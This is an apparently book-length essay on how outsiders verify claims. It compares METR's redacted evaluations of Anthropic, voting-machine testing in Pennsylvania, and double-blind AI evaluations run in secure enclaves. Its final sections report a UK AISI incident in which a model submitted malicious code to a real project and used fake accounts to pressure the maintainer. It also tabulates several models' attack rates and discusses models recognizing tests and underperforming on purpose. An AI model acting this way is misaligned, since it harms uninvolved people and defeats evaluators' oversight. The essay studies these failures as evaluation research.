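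These terms did not apply to everything METR published afterward. Five days later, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they had agreed to do the work before the announcement and had seen only Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. Without METR's disclosure, readers of the announcement could have wrongly assumed that the new terms covered the review.

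### The assessment of November 5, 2026

METR's largest study of Anthropic examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. If AI helps to build better AI, it could advance faster than the people responsible for its safety can keep up. The study took eleven weeks, from mid-August to late October, and the equivalent of two and a half full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and use of AI.

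METR concluded that Anthropic was likely improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported much the same. However, METR's claim was narrower. It applied to well-specified tasks, and METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

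The estimate relies heavily on an index that Anthropic maintains, its own version of a public score that combines many benchmarks. METR calculated that scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR thought this gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models. METR also guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, but called that judgment substantially uncertain.

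With so much room for interpretation, a skeptical reader would want the underlying evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by explaining that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and that it had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for the conclusions about risk. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some items were hard even to describe without revealing confidential information.

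The power to redact any non-public information is much broader than the narrow categories announced on October 15. The work began two months before that announcement, which may explain the difference. The public could not see the best evidence from the most intrusive study METR had done at Anthropic. METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Another expert with the same material might therefore have reached a different figure.

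Anthropic did not use its power to keep out every unwelcome finding. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a companion review of the company's August risk report, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The public version of the August report said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The private version gave some reason to doubt that the speedup was below 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), it put its central estimate just below 2 and said this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's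 leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

This is the best evidence in the series that an evaluator inside a company can give outsiders information they would not otherwise have. Readers of the public report could not have known how close the private estimate was to the threshold, and no test of a finished model would have revealed it.

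The main finding is harder to evaluate. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the assessment had led many people to expect faster progress. These readers relied mostly on METR's word. The conclusion may have been uncomfortable for Anthropic, but it also fitted Amodei's argument since September that AI development was accelerating and the industry should slow down.

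### A parliamentary committee asks for the full text

The House of Commons committee that covers business, science and trade wrote to Anthropic on November 27. Its chair, Liam Byrne, asked Pip White, who leads the company in the UK and Ireland, for the complete assessment or an explanation of each redaction by December 4, according to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026).

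White (2026) replied on the day of the deadline. Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but would not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information, because the material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. The letter did not address the redactions individually. "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," White wrote, calling this a trade-off the company was still assessing.

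Byrne replied with a new letter the same day. Byrne (2026) accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercial secrets, but pointed out that Anthropic could still show the report to the committee in confidence, and asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

Anthropic's stated reason is a reason against publication. If the concern is that competitors will learn something useful, giving the text to a committee that keeps it confidential is much less risky than publishing it, although members and their staff could leak it. The public still could not check anything, but the text would have readers whom Anthropic had not selected, and some of them would presumably look for mistakes. Byrne's letter is only a request, whereas Kenya's Supreme Court could hold the election commission's refusal against it.

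### METR's terms and the rules for observers

The 2005 Declaration of Principles lists what election observers should demand from a host. Its rules suit a public vote better than a private company, but they are a fair test of how much an outsider depends on the organization under review.

METR's access in October 2026 compares well with that of many election missions. The Declaration calls for full access, including to the technology, which the missions in Kenya apparently did not have. METR's team can use internal tools and talk to staff in the building. In 2025, its reviewers had documents and answers that Anthropic selected or prepared, with one interview as a cross-check.

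A country that hosts election observers should not limit their number or interfere in choosing them. Anthropic chose METR and admitted six people. It is also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture. But a developer that selects its evaluators can also turn one away. In September, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. White's letter nonetheless describes work with the UK's AI Security Institute as an important collaboration.

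The Declaration rules out nondisclosure agreements, while METR signed one in 2025. The comparison is harsh on METR because election officials can publish nearly everything except how each person voted. AI companies hold security details that could help an attacker, so some confidentiality is unavoidable. But security justifies only some of the redactions. Anthropic defended the November cuts mainly by arguing that the information could help other developers.

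Observers should be able to publish without interference. METR's terms have gone from a publication review to a possible veto, and then to no veto and limited redactions, but the November assessment did not have those limits. METR's right to disclose that a finding depends on missing material is valuable because readers can at least give that finding less weight. Election missions similarly list the places they could not enter.

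People who talk to observers should be safe from retaliation. Сизов reports that Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to METR. In 2025 the company told METR that its whistleblowing policies covered the sabotage report and that it had received no reports of noncompliance related to sabotage risks. Encouragement alone may not be enough for an employee whose information would embarrass management.

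Election observation missions should refuse money and infrastructure support from the government they are observing. METR takes no payment from Anthropic, but it accepts free tokens, the units in which companies sell the use of their models, and now works in Anthropic's offices on the company's laptops. Evaluators cannot easily inspect internal systems from outside those offices, so their use of company equipment matters less than who can withdraw it.

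METR does best at following the rule that a specialized observation mission must not seem to judge the whole election. It usually states which section of a report it reviewed, what it saw and under what terms. The observation missions in Kenya were less careful about this in their spoken remarks.

### The dispute over METR's independence

A month before the October terms came out, SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued against using METR for this job. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answered "No" and gave several reasons.

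METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the independence rules for accountants, and suggests that it hire an accounting firm to publicly review its conflicts of interest. Gyges also objects to the free tokens, and traces some of METR's funding to investors in Anthropic.

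Staffing is a simpler problem. METR has about 35 employees, by its own count, and Anthropic has thousands. Gyges doubts that METR could even record what the company is doing, let alone check it. The six people Anthropic admitted in October narrow that gap only slightly. They can study a few questions closely, as they did in the acceleration study, but they cannot monitor all of the company's work.

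Gyges also points out that METR's authority comes from Anthropic, which can withdraw it. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors work for the government, and a bank cannot remove them. A reader commenting under METR's summary of the Frontier Risk Report made a similar point: "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." Gyges would have preferred a legal agreement giving an auditor enforceable oversight powers.

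METR's published policies address some of these complaints. METR says on its website that it is funded by donations, has a conflict-of-interest policy, and discloses in its assessments any conflict it cannot remove. It also described the influence of its relationships with companies in the Frontier Risk Report before most critics did. Anthropic says evaluators should not own equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Its October terms also partly address one of the complaints, because a company without a veto must allow a critical conclusion to be published, even if it can later end the arrangement.

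METR's record also counts against the idea that it serves only to make AI companies look accountable. It told the public that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, that the company may have crossed its own warning threshold, and that most of the best evidence in the November assessment was missing. An evaluator controlled by the company would probably not have published all three. But METR also agreed in 2025, in May 2026 and again in November that the risk under review was low. It may well have been right each time, but skeptics have no independent way to check whether it was being accurate or just friendly to the company, and METR has acknowledged leaving out some unflattering claims.

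A second evaluator could help with that. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic says it is in early discussions with Hugging Face about evaluation. If another team, with different friends and funders, saw the redacted evidence and independently arrived at a figure near two, skeptics would have better grounds to believe it. If that team got 1.3, skeptics would learn how much of the original estimate had depended on METR's judgment.

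## Public tests of voting machines in Northampton County, Pennsylvania

METR's readers cannot see the evidence it saw, so they have to rely on its judgment. A logic-and-accuracy test requires less trust, because anyone in the room can compare the machine's total with the correct total. American officials have tested machines this way for more than a century, and all fifty states require it. Northampton County, in eastern Pennsylvania, tested its machines before the November 2019 and November 2023 elections, but both times it missed a fault that became obvious on election day.

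### How the test works

The Pennsylvania Department of State revised its instructions four months after the second failure, in its *Directive on Logic & Accuracy Testing* (2024). At least 40 days before an election, the county must send written notice of the test to the party chairs and to any citizens' group that has registered for it. It should also give the public 48 hours' notice.

Officials then prepare a test deck, a set of marked ballots whose totals they have worked out in advance. The deck must contain valid votes for every choice, as well as ballots that the machine should flag, such as one with too many votes in a contest. The directive strongly discourages counties from relying only on automated tests or on ballots the vendor has printed.

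On the day of the test, a team from both parties sets the machine to election mode and prints a "zero tape," a paper strip showing that the machine holds no votes. The team feeds in the deck, closes the polls as it would on election night, prints the totals and compares them with the expected numbers. If even one vote is wrong, the test fails, and the team has to find the cause and run the deck again until it gets two error-free results. Officials then clear the test votes and lock and seal the machine. If anyone changes the election files later, the county has to test the ballots again.

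Spectators may watch the test, but they may not photocopy the reports or photograph the seals. The directive does not provide for them to add their own ballots, so they can see only whether the machine passed the test that officials chose.

### Why the test deck needs unequal numbers

Suppose Ames and Boyd are running for judge, and a scanner is wrongly set up to count Ames's votes for Boyd and Boyd's for Ames. The scanner passes if the test deck has one vote for each candidate, because it still reports one vote each. It fails if the deck has one vote for Ames and two for Boyd, because it reports two for Ames and one for Boyd. The same problem can arise between two contests when a scanner records the answers to one yes-or-no question under another.

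| Fault | Votes in the test deck | What the faulty scanner reports | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ames and Boyd swapped | Ames 1, Boyd 1 | Ames 1, Boyd 1 | Passes |
| Ames and Boyd swapped | Ames 1, Boyd 2 | Ames 2, Boyd 1 | Fails |
| Questions 1 and 2 swapped | Both questions: 2 yes, 1 no | Both questions: 2 yes, 1 no | Passes |
| Questions 1 and 2 swapped | Question 1: 2 yes, 1 no. Question 2: 1 yes, 2 no | Question 1: 1 yes, 2 no. Question 2: 2 yes, 1 no | Fails |

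A test deck that gives each candidate in a contest a different number of votes can still miss some faults. *Improving the Security of United States Elections with Robust Optimization* (Crimmins, Halderman and Sturt, 2023) gives the example of a six-ballot deck for a presidential race with three candidates and a Senate race with two. The first candidate in each race gets one vote, the second gets two, and the third presidential candidate gets three. If the machine swaps the votes of the second presidential candidate and the second Senate candidate, both still have two votes and the test misses the fault. Because fewer people vote in minor contests, an attacker could take votes from a presidential candidate by making the same kind of swap with a candidate for a minor office.

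Giving every candidate across the whole ballot a different number of votes would expose any swap, but with 100 candidates, at least one would need 100 votes, each on a separate ballot. Crimmins and colleagues instead wrote a program that finds the shortest deck guaranteed to expose every swap. For the 6,928 versions of the ballot in Michigan's November 2022 election, these decks needed only 1.2 percent more ballots on average than the state's usual ones. Michigan's election bureau tried the method in real elections the following summer.

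Pennsylvania's directive is looser. It strongly recommends giving each choice in a contest a different number of votes, and it bans test decks that give every choice one vote. But it also allows alternating totals such as two, one, two, one, and a machine that swapped the first and third candidates' votes would pass a test with those totals.

### November 2019: 164 votes out of 55,000 ballots

Northampton bought its machines, the ExpressVote XL, from Election Systems & Software (ES&S) in 2019 and first used them that November. The voter makes choices on a touchscreen, and the machine prints them on a card as text and as a barcode. The voter can read the text through a window before casting the ballot, but the machine counts the votes from the barcode.

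On November 5, voters complained that the screens ignored their choices or selected the wrong candidate. That evening, the totals in a race for two judgeships were plainly wrong. Abe Kassis, a Democrat, had 164 votes out of 55,000 ballots, according to a New York Times report quoted in AlterNet's *There are concerns for 2020* (2019). Hess (2019), the county's acting registrar, said in *Statement from Northampton County's Election Office* that the problem became apparent at the first reading of the results and that the state told the county to count the paper cards instead. The cards showed that Kassis had won one of the seats (Lehigh Valley Press, 2019).

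ES&S investigated and took the blame. It had not set up the machines for a ballot layout used for candidates running for both parties, and about 30 percent of the county's roughly 320 machines had badly calibrated screens, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Pennsylvania election fiasco with new voting machines* (2019). Spotlight PA (2020) reported that in the judges' race, the machines treated a box of instructions as a candidate and gave it the votes of people who had chosen the whole Republican ticket. The company said the counting errors affected only ballots on which voters had chosen a whole party ticket, but that does not obviously explain why the machines recorded only 164 votes for a major-party candidate.

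The county's Democratic chair, Matthew Munsey, called the test before this election "awful." He told Carter Walker that the county had let the machines generate their own test ballots and run them automatically (*Missing voting machine documents raise concern about Pa. county's testing processes*, 2024). Nobody has to touch the screen in such a test, so it was unlikely to reveal poor calibration. The counting fault should still have shown up in the printed totals. An ES&S executive admitted to WITF (2019), a public broadcaster, that the company had told county workers to review the tapes "but not how to review the tapes."

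The county could determine who had won from the paper cards because the cards were right and only the count was wrong. But it could not tell from the cards whether each one showed what the voter wanted. If the screen registered the wrong name and the voter did not check the card, the card would be legible but record the wrong vote.

Leaders of both main parties in the county wanted an outside computer scientist to examine the machines. The county council refused, citing the scientist's links to a former Green Party presidential candidate. Munsey objected that ES&S made and sold the machines: "Of course, they're going to give it a clean bill of health." WITF (2019) reported that county officials unanimously voted no confidence in the ExpressVote XL that December, but the county kept using it.

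### November 2023: two judges' answers reversed

On November 7, 2023, voters decided whether two state judges, Jack Panella and Victor Stabile, should each serve another ten-year term. An ES&S employee had misprogrammed the printed cards, so the text showed a voter's answer about Panella under Stabile's name and vice versa. The error was visible only on the cards of voters who gave the two judges different answers.

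For the test that October, staff had entered the ballots by hand, which was an improvement on 2019. But they had not tried a split ballot, with "yes" for one judge and "no" for the other, and a county spokeswoman told Spotlight PA (2023) that the testing was incomplete. Comparing totals would not have exposed this fault, whatever totals the county had chosen, because the barcodes were correct. To find it, someone had to enter a split ballot and read the card. Unequal totals would have helped indirectly, because if one judge gets two "yes" votes from three ballots and the other gets one, at least one ballot must be split.

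In the ACLU of Pennsylvania's letter *Follow up regarding Electronic voting system issues on Election Day* (2023), seven civic groups urged the county to inspect the printed cards as well as confirm the totals. They also asked for proper written notice of the tests so that observers could attend.

Voters found the error within about 15 minutes. The polls opened at 7 a.m., and two polling places had called the county by about 7:15, according to Armchair Lehigh Valley's *In Norco, ‘clerical error’ reverses votes in ballot printouts*. Most voters may not read their cards carefully, but a few attentive voters are enough to catch a fault that affects machines across a county. They can also show an official the fault by making the same choices again, which they could not do if a hacked machine changed only an occasional vote.

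Officials at first told polling places to hand out paper ballots, but the civic groups said each precinct had only 25 emergency ballots. County judge Abe Kassis, the candidate whose votes had gone missing in 2019, then ordered voting to continue on the machines, with a warning that the card would show the two answers reversed. Covey (2025), writing for the Commonwealth Court in *PA Fair Elections v. Pennsylvania Department of State*, wrote that other judges issued slightly different orders during the day, which confused voters.

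The paper record was much less useful than in 2019. On a split ballot the text and the barcode disagreed, and the card could not show which was right. Officials could correct for the reversal, but only if they accepted the company's account of what had gone wrong. Nobody could have told whether a confused voter had switched the answers on purpose to make the card look right. The county's Republican chair argued, according to TribLive, that the audit trail no longer showed what voters had intended. Both judges won by wide margins statewide, so the outcome was not in doubt, but the objection would have been serious in a close race.

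The same software prints the card and counts the vote, so the machine's software independence depends on voters reading the card. The governor's Office of General Counsel nevertheless dismissed a complaint against the machine. The Commonwealth Court upheld the dismissal in May 2025, partly because the complainants had no evidence that the machine had recorded votes wrongly. Judge Patricia McCullough agreed with the result but wrote that the inaccurate cards had violated federal law and that proper testing would have caught the error.

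The county also could not prove what it had tested, although it and every other county in Pennsylvania had certified to the state that their testing was complete. Carter Walker spent nearly 14 hours going through the records of the October test and found more than 150 documents or sets of documents missing. None of the checklists listed a machine's serial number. On one, the inspector had answered "no" to every question, which would mean the machine had failed, but nobody could tell which machine it was or whether voters had used it. The county's election director replied that the canvass proved the machines had worked, because officials compare the machines' printed totals with the results they report. That comparison can show that officials copied the totals correctly, but it doesn't test whether the machines counted correctly.

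After Walker's findings, the county gave each machine its own checklist, told testers to fill in the serial number and added a section for a supervisor. A bill introduced in the Pennsylvania General Assembly in 2025 would write testing requirements into state law.

### Fifty sets of rules

A test that satisfies one state's rules might not satisfy another's. *Logic and Accuracy Testing* (Walker, Bajaj, Crimmins and Halderman, 2022), the first detailed nationwide review of testing practice, found that states' tests "vary dramatically in scope, transparency, and rigorousness." The review came out more than a year before Northampton's second failed test.

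Crimmins and colleagues found that all the common ways of designing a test deck give every yes-or-no question the same totals, so the test misses a machine that swaps the votes on two whole questions. Under Pennsylvania's 2024 directive, counties should vary the totals from one question to the next. A county that follows the common practice instead could miss such a swap even with the public watching, so a public test is weak evidence for a skeptic who does not know what is in the deck.

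Many jurisdictions hire the same vendor to program the machines and design the test. Crimmins and colleagues show that a dishonest vendor could rig a machine and then supply a test deck that misses the change, even under some of the strictest state rules. In Northampton in 2023, ES&S programmed the machines and also helped check them, by training the inspectors and supplying some of those inspectors itself. Nobody has shown any dishonesty there.

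Set-up errors still happen. On November 3, 2026, machines in all but one municipality in Westchester County, New York, failed to accept ballots after a programming update, according to Katz (2026), in *Programming update led to Westchester election machine problems; county executive ‘furious’*.

### Software that behaves well during the test

The faults in Northampton were mistakes, and they were present both during the test and on election day. Software written to cheat can behave correctly during a test and misbehave later. Crimmins and colleagues compare this with the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which cars cut their emissions only during official tests. Voting machines have internal clocks, and Wallach (2019), in *On the security of ballot marking devices*, points out that malicious software could behave correctly until election day. Setting the machine to election mode removes one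 clue that a test is under way, but a few dozen ballots cast in quick succession still don't resemble a day of voting. Evaluation awareness creates a similar problem for people who test AI models.

Parallel testing is meant to remove these clues. Officials pick some machines at random and set them up on election day in a warehouse instead of a polling place. Operators enter a full day's votes from a script, and in the evening they compare the machines' totals with the script. Software programmed to miscount votes only on election day should miscount them on these machines too. An attacker cannot program it in advance to count correctly on the test machines, because they are chosen at random.

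The chance of catching an attack depends on how many machines the attacker has rigged. If 32 of a county's 320 machines were rigged, a random draw of ten would include at least one of them about 66 percent of the time. If only three were rigged, the chance would be about 9 percent, and three machines might be enough to change the result of a close local race.

A rigged machine could still pass a public test. Wallach describes software that counts votes correctly until it receives a "secret knock," an odd input that no sensible test script would contain. Machines tested in the warehouse would never receive it, but accomplices could enter it at polling places, at considerable risk of exposing the conspiracy. Rigged software could also try to recognize a test by how the operators behave, since people following a script may work faster or change their minds less often than real voters.

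Only a few jurisdictions have used parallel testing. If officials caught a machine altering votes this way, they would know that something was wrong with the election, but not how many other machines had done so or how many votes they had changed. To find the real winner, they would need paper ballots that voters had marked or checked themselves.

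## Testing an AI model with questions its developer cannot see

A vendor that knows which ballots officials will use to test a voting machine can rig the machine to pass. An AI developer that knows the test questions has a similar advantage, and may use it without meaning to, because developers train models on enormous collections of text. If the questions end up in that text, the model can learn the answers.

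### Why an ordinary outside test is weak evidence

Outside evaluators usually test a commercial model by sending questions over the internet to its developer's computers, which run the model and return the answers. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) point out in *Double Blind Evals* that this gives the developer the questions in plain text. The developer can read them and train later models on them. Contracts and promises not to keep logs reduce the risk, but the evaluator has to trust the developer to honor them, and even a careful company could accidentally include the questions in its training data.

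The evaluator also cannot tell which model answered. A developer could route the questions to a more cautious version than the one it sells. It can mislead people without swapping models, too. Trask and colleagues cite a developer that entered 27 private versions of its models on a public ranking site and then published the top scorer. MINT Research's *AVERI tested Gemini on prompts Google was never allowed to see* identifies the company as Meta.

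Leaked questions seem to be common. According to Trask and colleagues, Xu and others found strong evidence of leaks in 2024 for roughly half of the 31 models they examined. MLCommons (2026), a consortium that develops AI tests, reports that 26 such tests had a median longevity score of 5 out of 100 under a framework called BenchRisk. Many tests lose their value because models memorize the answers or developers learn to game them. AILuminate, the consortium's own safety test, scored 75, partly because MLCommons administers it privately and keeps sets of questions in reserve.

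An evaluator could avoid these problems by running the model on its own computers. It would need the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, which developers guard closely because no one can copy the model without them. Trask and colleagues know of no case in which a developer gave an outside evaluator the unprotected weights of a frontier model so that the evaluator could keep its test secret.

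### The pilot of August 2026

On August 27, 2026, Google DeepMind announced a test in which the developer and the evaluator could keep the model and the questions secret from each other. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares the usual problem to an exam whose questions a student has already seen. The pilot brought the model and the questions together inside a sealed part of a computer in Google's cloud. It tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small, cheap model that had been on general release for about a year.

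Google held the weights and the code for running the model. MLCommons supplied questions from AILuminate's reserve, which no model had ever processed. The questions covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI encrypted them, and it alone decrypted and graded the answers. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched the nonprofit in January 2026. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own private questions, designed to draw out content harmful in Singapore's context. OpenMined, another nonprofit, provided PySyft, the software the parties used to submit their code and approve each other's.

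OpenMined had tried the idea in 2024 with Anthropic and the British government's AI institute. That trial used GPT-2, an old model whose weights were already public, and five rows from a public set of biology questions. OpenMined acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the trial did not reach its main goal, because neither Anthropic nor the institute had put confidential material at risk.

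### What the hardware did

The sealed part of the computer is called a secure enclave. The pilot used an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100, a chip for running AI models. Both support enclaves. When an enclave starts, the processor creates a new key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. The processor destroys the key when the enclave stops. Someone with physical access to the machine would find only scrambled data.

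Encryption hides the questions, but AVERI also needed to know what the software inside would do with them, which is the purpose of attestation. As each layer of software loads, the computer calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software. The processor signs the list of hashes with a key derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into it. The manufacturer publishes certificates for these keys, so outsiders can check that the signature came from a genuine chip.

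In the full design, each party sends the enclave a random number and checks that it appears in the signed report, which shows that the report is new. The party then compares the hashes with those of the software it expects, and uploads its data only if they all match. The software is public, so anyone can rebuild it and calculate the correct hashes. If Google substituted another program, one honest outsider could expose the switch by publishing the mismatch.

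Neither side wanted to show the other all of its code, because Google's code for running the model and an evaluator's code for grading can both contain trade secrets. Each may therefore black out parts, but the hidden parts may call only basic operations from an approved list. Nothing on the list can send data out of the enclave, so an evaluator can approve Google's code without reading all of it.

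When all of this works, attestation proves that a genuine chip is running the software both sides approved but, as with voting machines, not that the software is free of faults. Trask and colleagues also do not describe any check that Google loaded the same weights it used in its public service, so the pilot did not establish which model Google's customers were using.

### Where AVERI still had to trust Google

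Isaac and colleagues write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts," but the technical report supports a weaker claim. Running Gemini entirely on open-source components would have taken too much engineering work, so the enclave included some of Google's own code, which outsiders could not inspect or restrict to the approved list. AVERI knew and accepted this. In principle, that code could have copied the questions out, though nobody has suggested that it did.

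The enclave's operating system also came from Google. The company publishes the system's source code and expected hashes, and outsiders have validated the build process, but they cannot reproduce an individual build because that requires private signing keys. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report. AVERI therefore relied partly on Google to confirm whether Google's machine was running the right software.

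The hardware's protection assumes that the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer will not work together against the user. In this pilot, Google was the cloud provider and also owned the model, so the company with the most obvious reason to look at the questions controlled the building where the machine stood. Seeing them would still have required the manufacturer's help or a flaw in the system, making it much harder than reading a log file. Using another company's cloud would remove some of the doubt, but Google would then have to trust that company's machines with the model's weights.

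According to MINT Research, AVERI gave Google a confidential report on the pilot with qualitative findings and some small-scale numbers, and the partners published only the method. People who doubt Google's safety claims therefore learned that such a test is possible, but not how Gemini did on it.

Most of what they did learn came from organizations with some connection to Google. Half of the technical report's thirty authors list Google as an affiliation, and OpenMined lists Google among its early funders. AVERI took no payment for the pilot and refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives, but it accepts free use of models from several of these companies, including Google DeepMind.

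The public also cannot judge whether a test with secret questions was difficult or fair, so skeptics have to trust AVERI and MLCommons on that point. The testers could help by publishing a separate hash of each question before the test and releasing the less dangerous questions once they retire the set. Anyone could then confirm that the released questions were the originals. The testers could also publish the score without revealing any questions.

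The extra computing required is a smaller obstacle. Trask and colleagues put it at less than 5 percent, based on Nvidia's measurements, and say that legal agreements and code review were the main bottleneck. But the pilot ran a small model on one AI chip. The largest models need many chips working together, and the partners have not yet shown that the method works at that scale.

### Models that recognize a test

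An enclave can hide questions from the developer, but the model still has to process them. If the model detects that it is being tested, it may answer more carefully than it would for a customer. MLCommons says experts wrote the AILuminate questions to be clear-cut and easy to assess, and acknowledges that "they are not real prompts." Writing questions to be easy to grade may also make them easier to recognize as a test. Trask and colleagues do not report whether Gemini showed any sign of detecting that it was being tested.

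Developers have noticed the problem in their own tests. According to The Information, Anthropic found that its non-public Mythos model mentioned being tested more often than its predecessors did. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) covers a much more capable model than the one in the pilot. Its assessment of chemical, biological and nuclear risks includes a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance.

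The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had to investigate one of its own tests. In July 2026 it asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model's usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

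In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says the attempt caused no real-world harm. The model had stated in its reasoning that the people it was targeting were simulated.

### What the replay found

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the incident for the institute with simulated tools and no internet access (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They restarted the task from a summary of the model's earlier work and added as many as 16 statements or clues that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run. When the researchers asked it directly, it usually said that attacking would harm a real person.

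This limits any test made up of questions, even secret ones. A tester who only asked Mythos 5 about the attack would have recorded a reassuring answer and missed what the model did when it had a task to finish. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also frequently attacked in situations where they said that attacking would cause harm, although for some of them the gap between their answers and their actions depended on how the researchers worded the question.

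Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task, and read its chain of thought to see why it did not try in the other runs.

| Model | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason for not attacking, according to the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
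| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Anthropic's newer models look much safer than Mythos 5 on these figures, but they also raised the possibility that they were in an alignment test much more often. Mythos 5 did so in only 2 percent of runs. When the researchers asked it afterward what the exercise was for, 45 percent of its answers identified an alignment test. The question may have prompted some of those guesses, but the gap suggests that a model can infer more than it writes unprompted.

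The institute therefore cannot say how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from the model getting better at recognizing tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about which explanation is right. A skeptic cannot settle this from the attack rates alone.

GPT-6 Astra's result is unclear for a different reason. In 89 percent of runs, it stated that its tool results were fabricated. A model that believes nobody real is involved may do things it would otherwise avoid, so the test could overstate the danger. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) reports that the institute had already worked to make the simulation more realistic. The model identified some real flaws in the simulation but also described others that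 did not exist.

A tester also cannot simply discard the runs in which a model describes its surroundings as fake, because models sometimes describe real situations that way. Mythos 5 described a real person as fake in July. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite an OpenAI system card from September 2026 that reports similar reasoning in 0.76 percent of the company's real internal traffic. They recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence even when the model describes its situation as a simulation.

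### Mixing test cases into real use

In parallel testing, election officials try to make a voting machine's test look like a day of real voting. The closest equivalent for an AI model would be to mix test cases into its ordinary work so that neither the model nor the developer could identify them. Evaluators might open regular customer accounts, write the way customers do and spread their questions over several weeks.

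Using an enclave is hard to combine with the double-blind design. An enclave hides the questions from the developer by moving the model to a machine where every request is a test. Ordinary requests go through the developer's computers, where the developer can read them. To hide both the questions and the fact that they are a test, a developer would have to serve real customers from enclaves as well. Until then, evaluators could use each hidden question once and retire it, which would require many questions. The first version of AILuminate had 24,000.

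Some test questions would stand out because few customers ask them, such as how to make a nerve agent. An account that asked them repeatedly could trigger the developer's checks for misuse, and the developer might then block the account or work out who was behind it. If the evaluator warned the developer in advance to prevent this, the developer would know about the test.

Agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools, are even harder to test this way because they need something to act on. In the institute's simulated challenges, most models considered, in a majority of runs, whether the internet services they used were real. Connecting them to the real internet would remove this clue that they are being tested, but it could also lead to another incident like the one in July. The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests. Election officials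 have an easier task because they can discard the test votes.

One possible middle course is to test models in a simulated workplace. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four frontier models in the role of coding assistants at an AI company and found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research. How reassuring this is depends on whether the models behaved as they would have at a real company, which the absence of sabotage does not show.

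### What a pass can support

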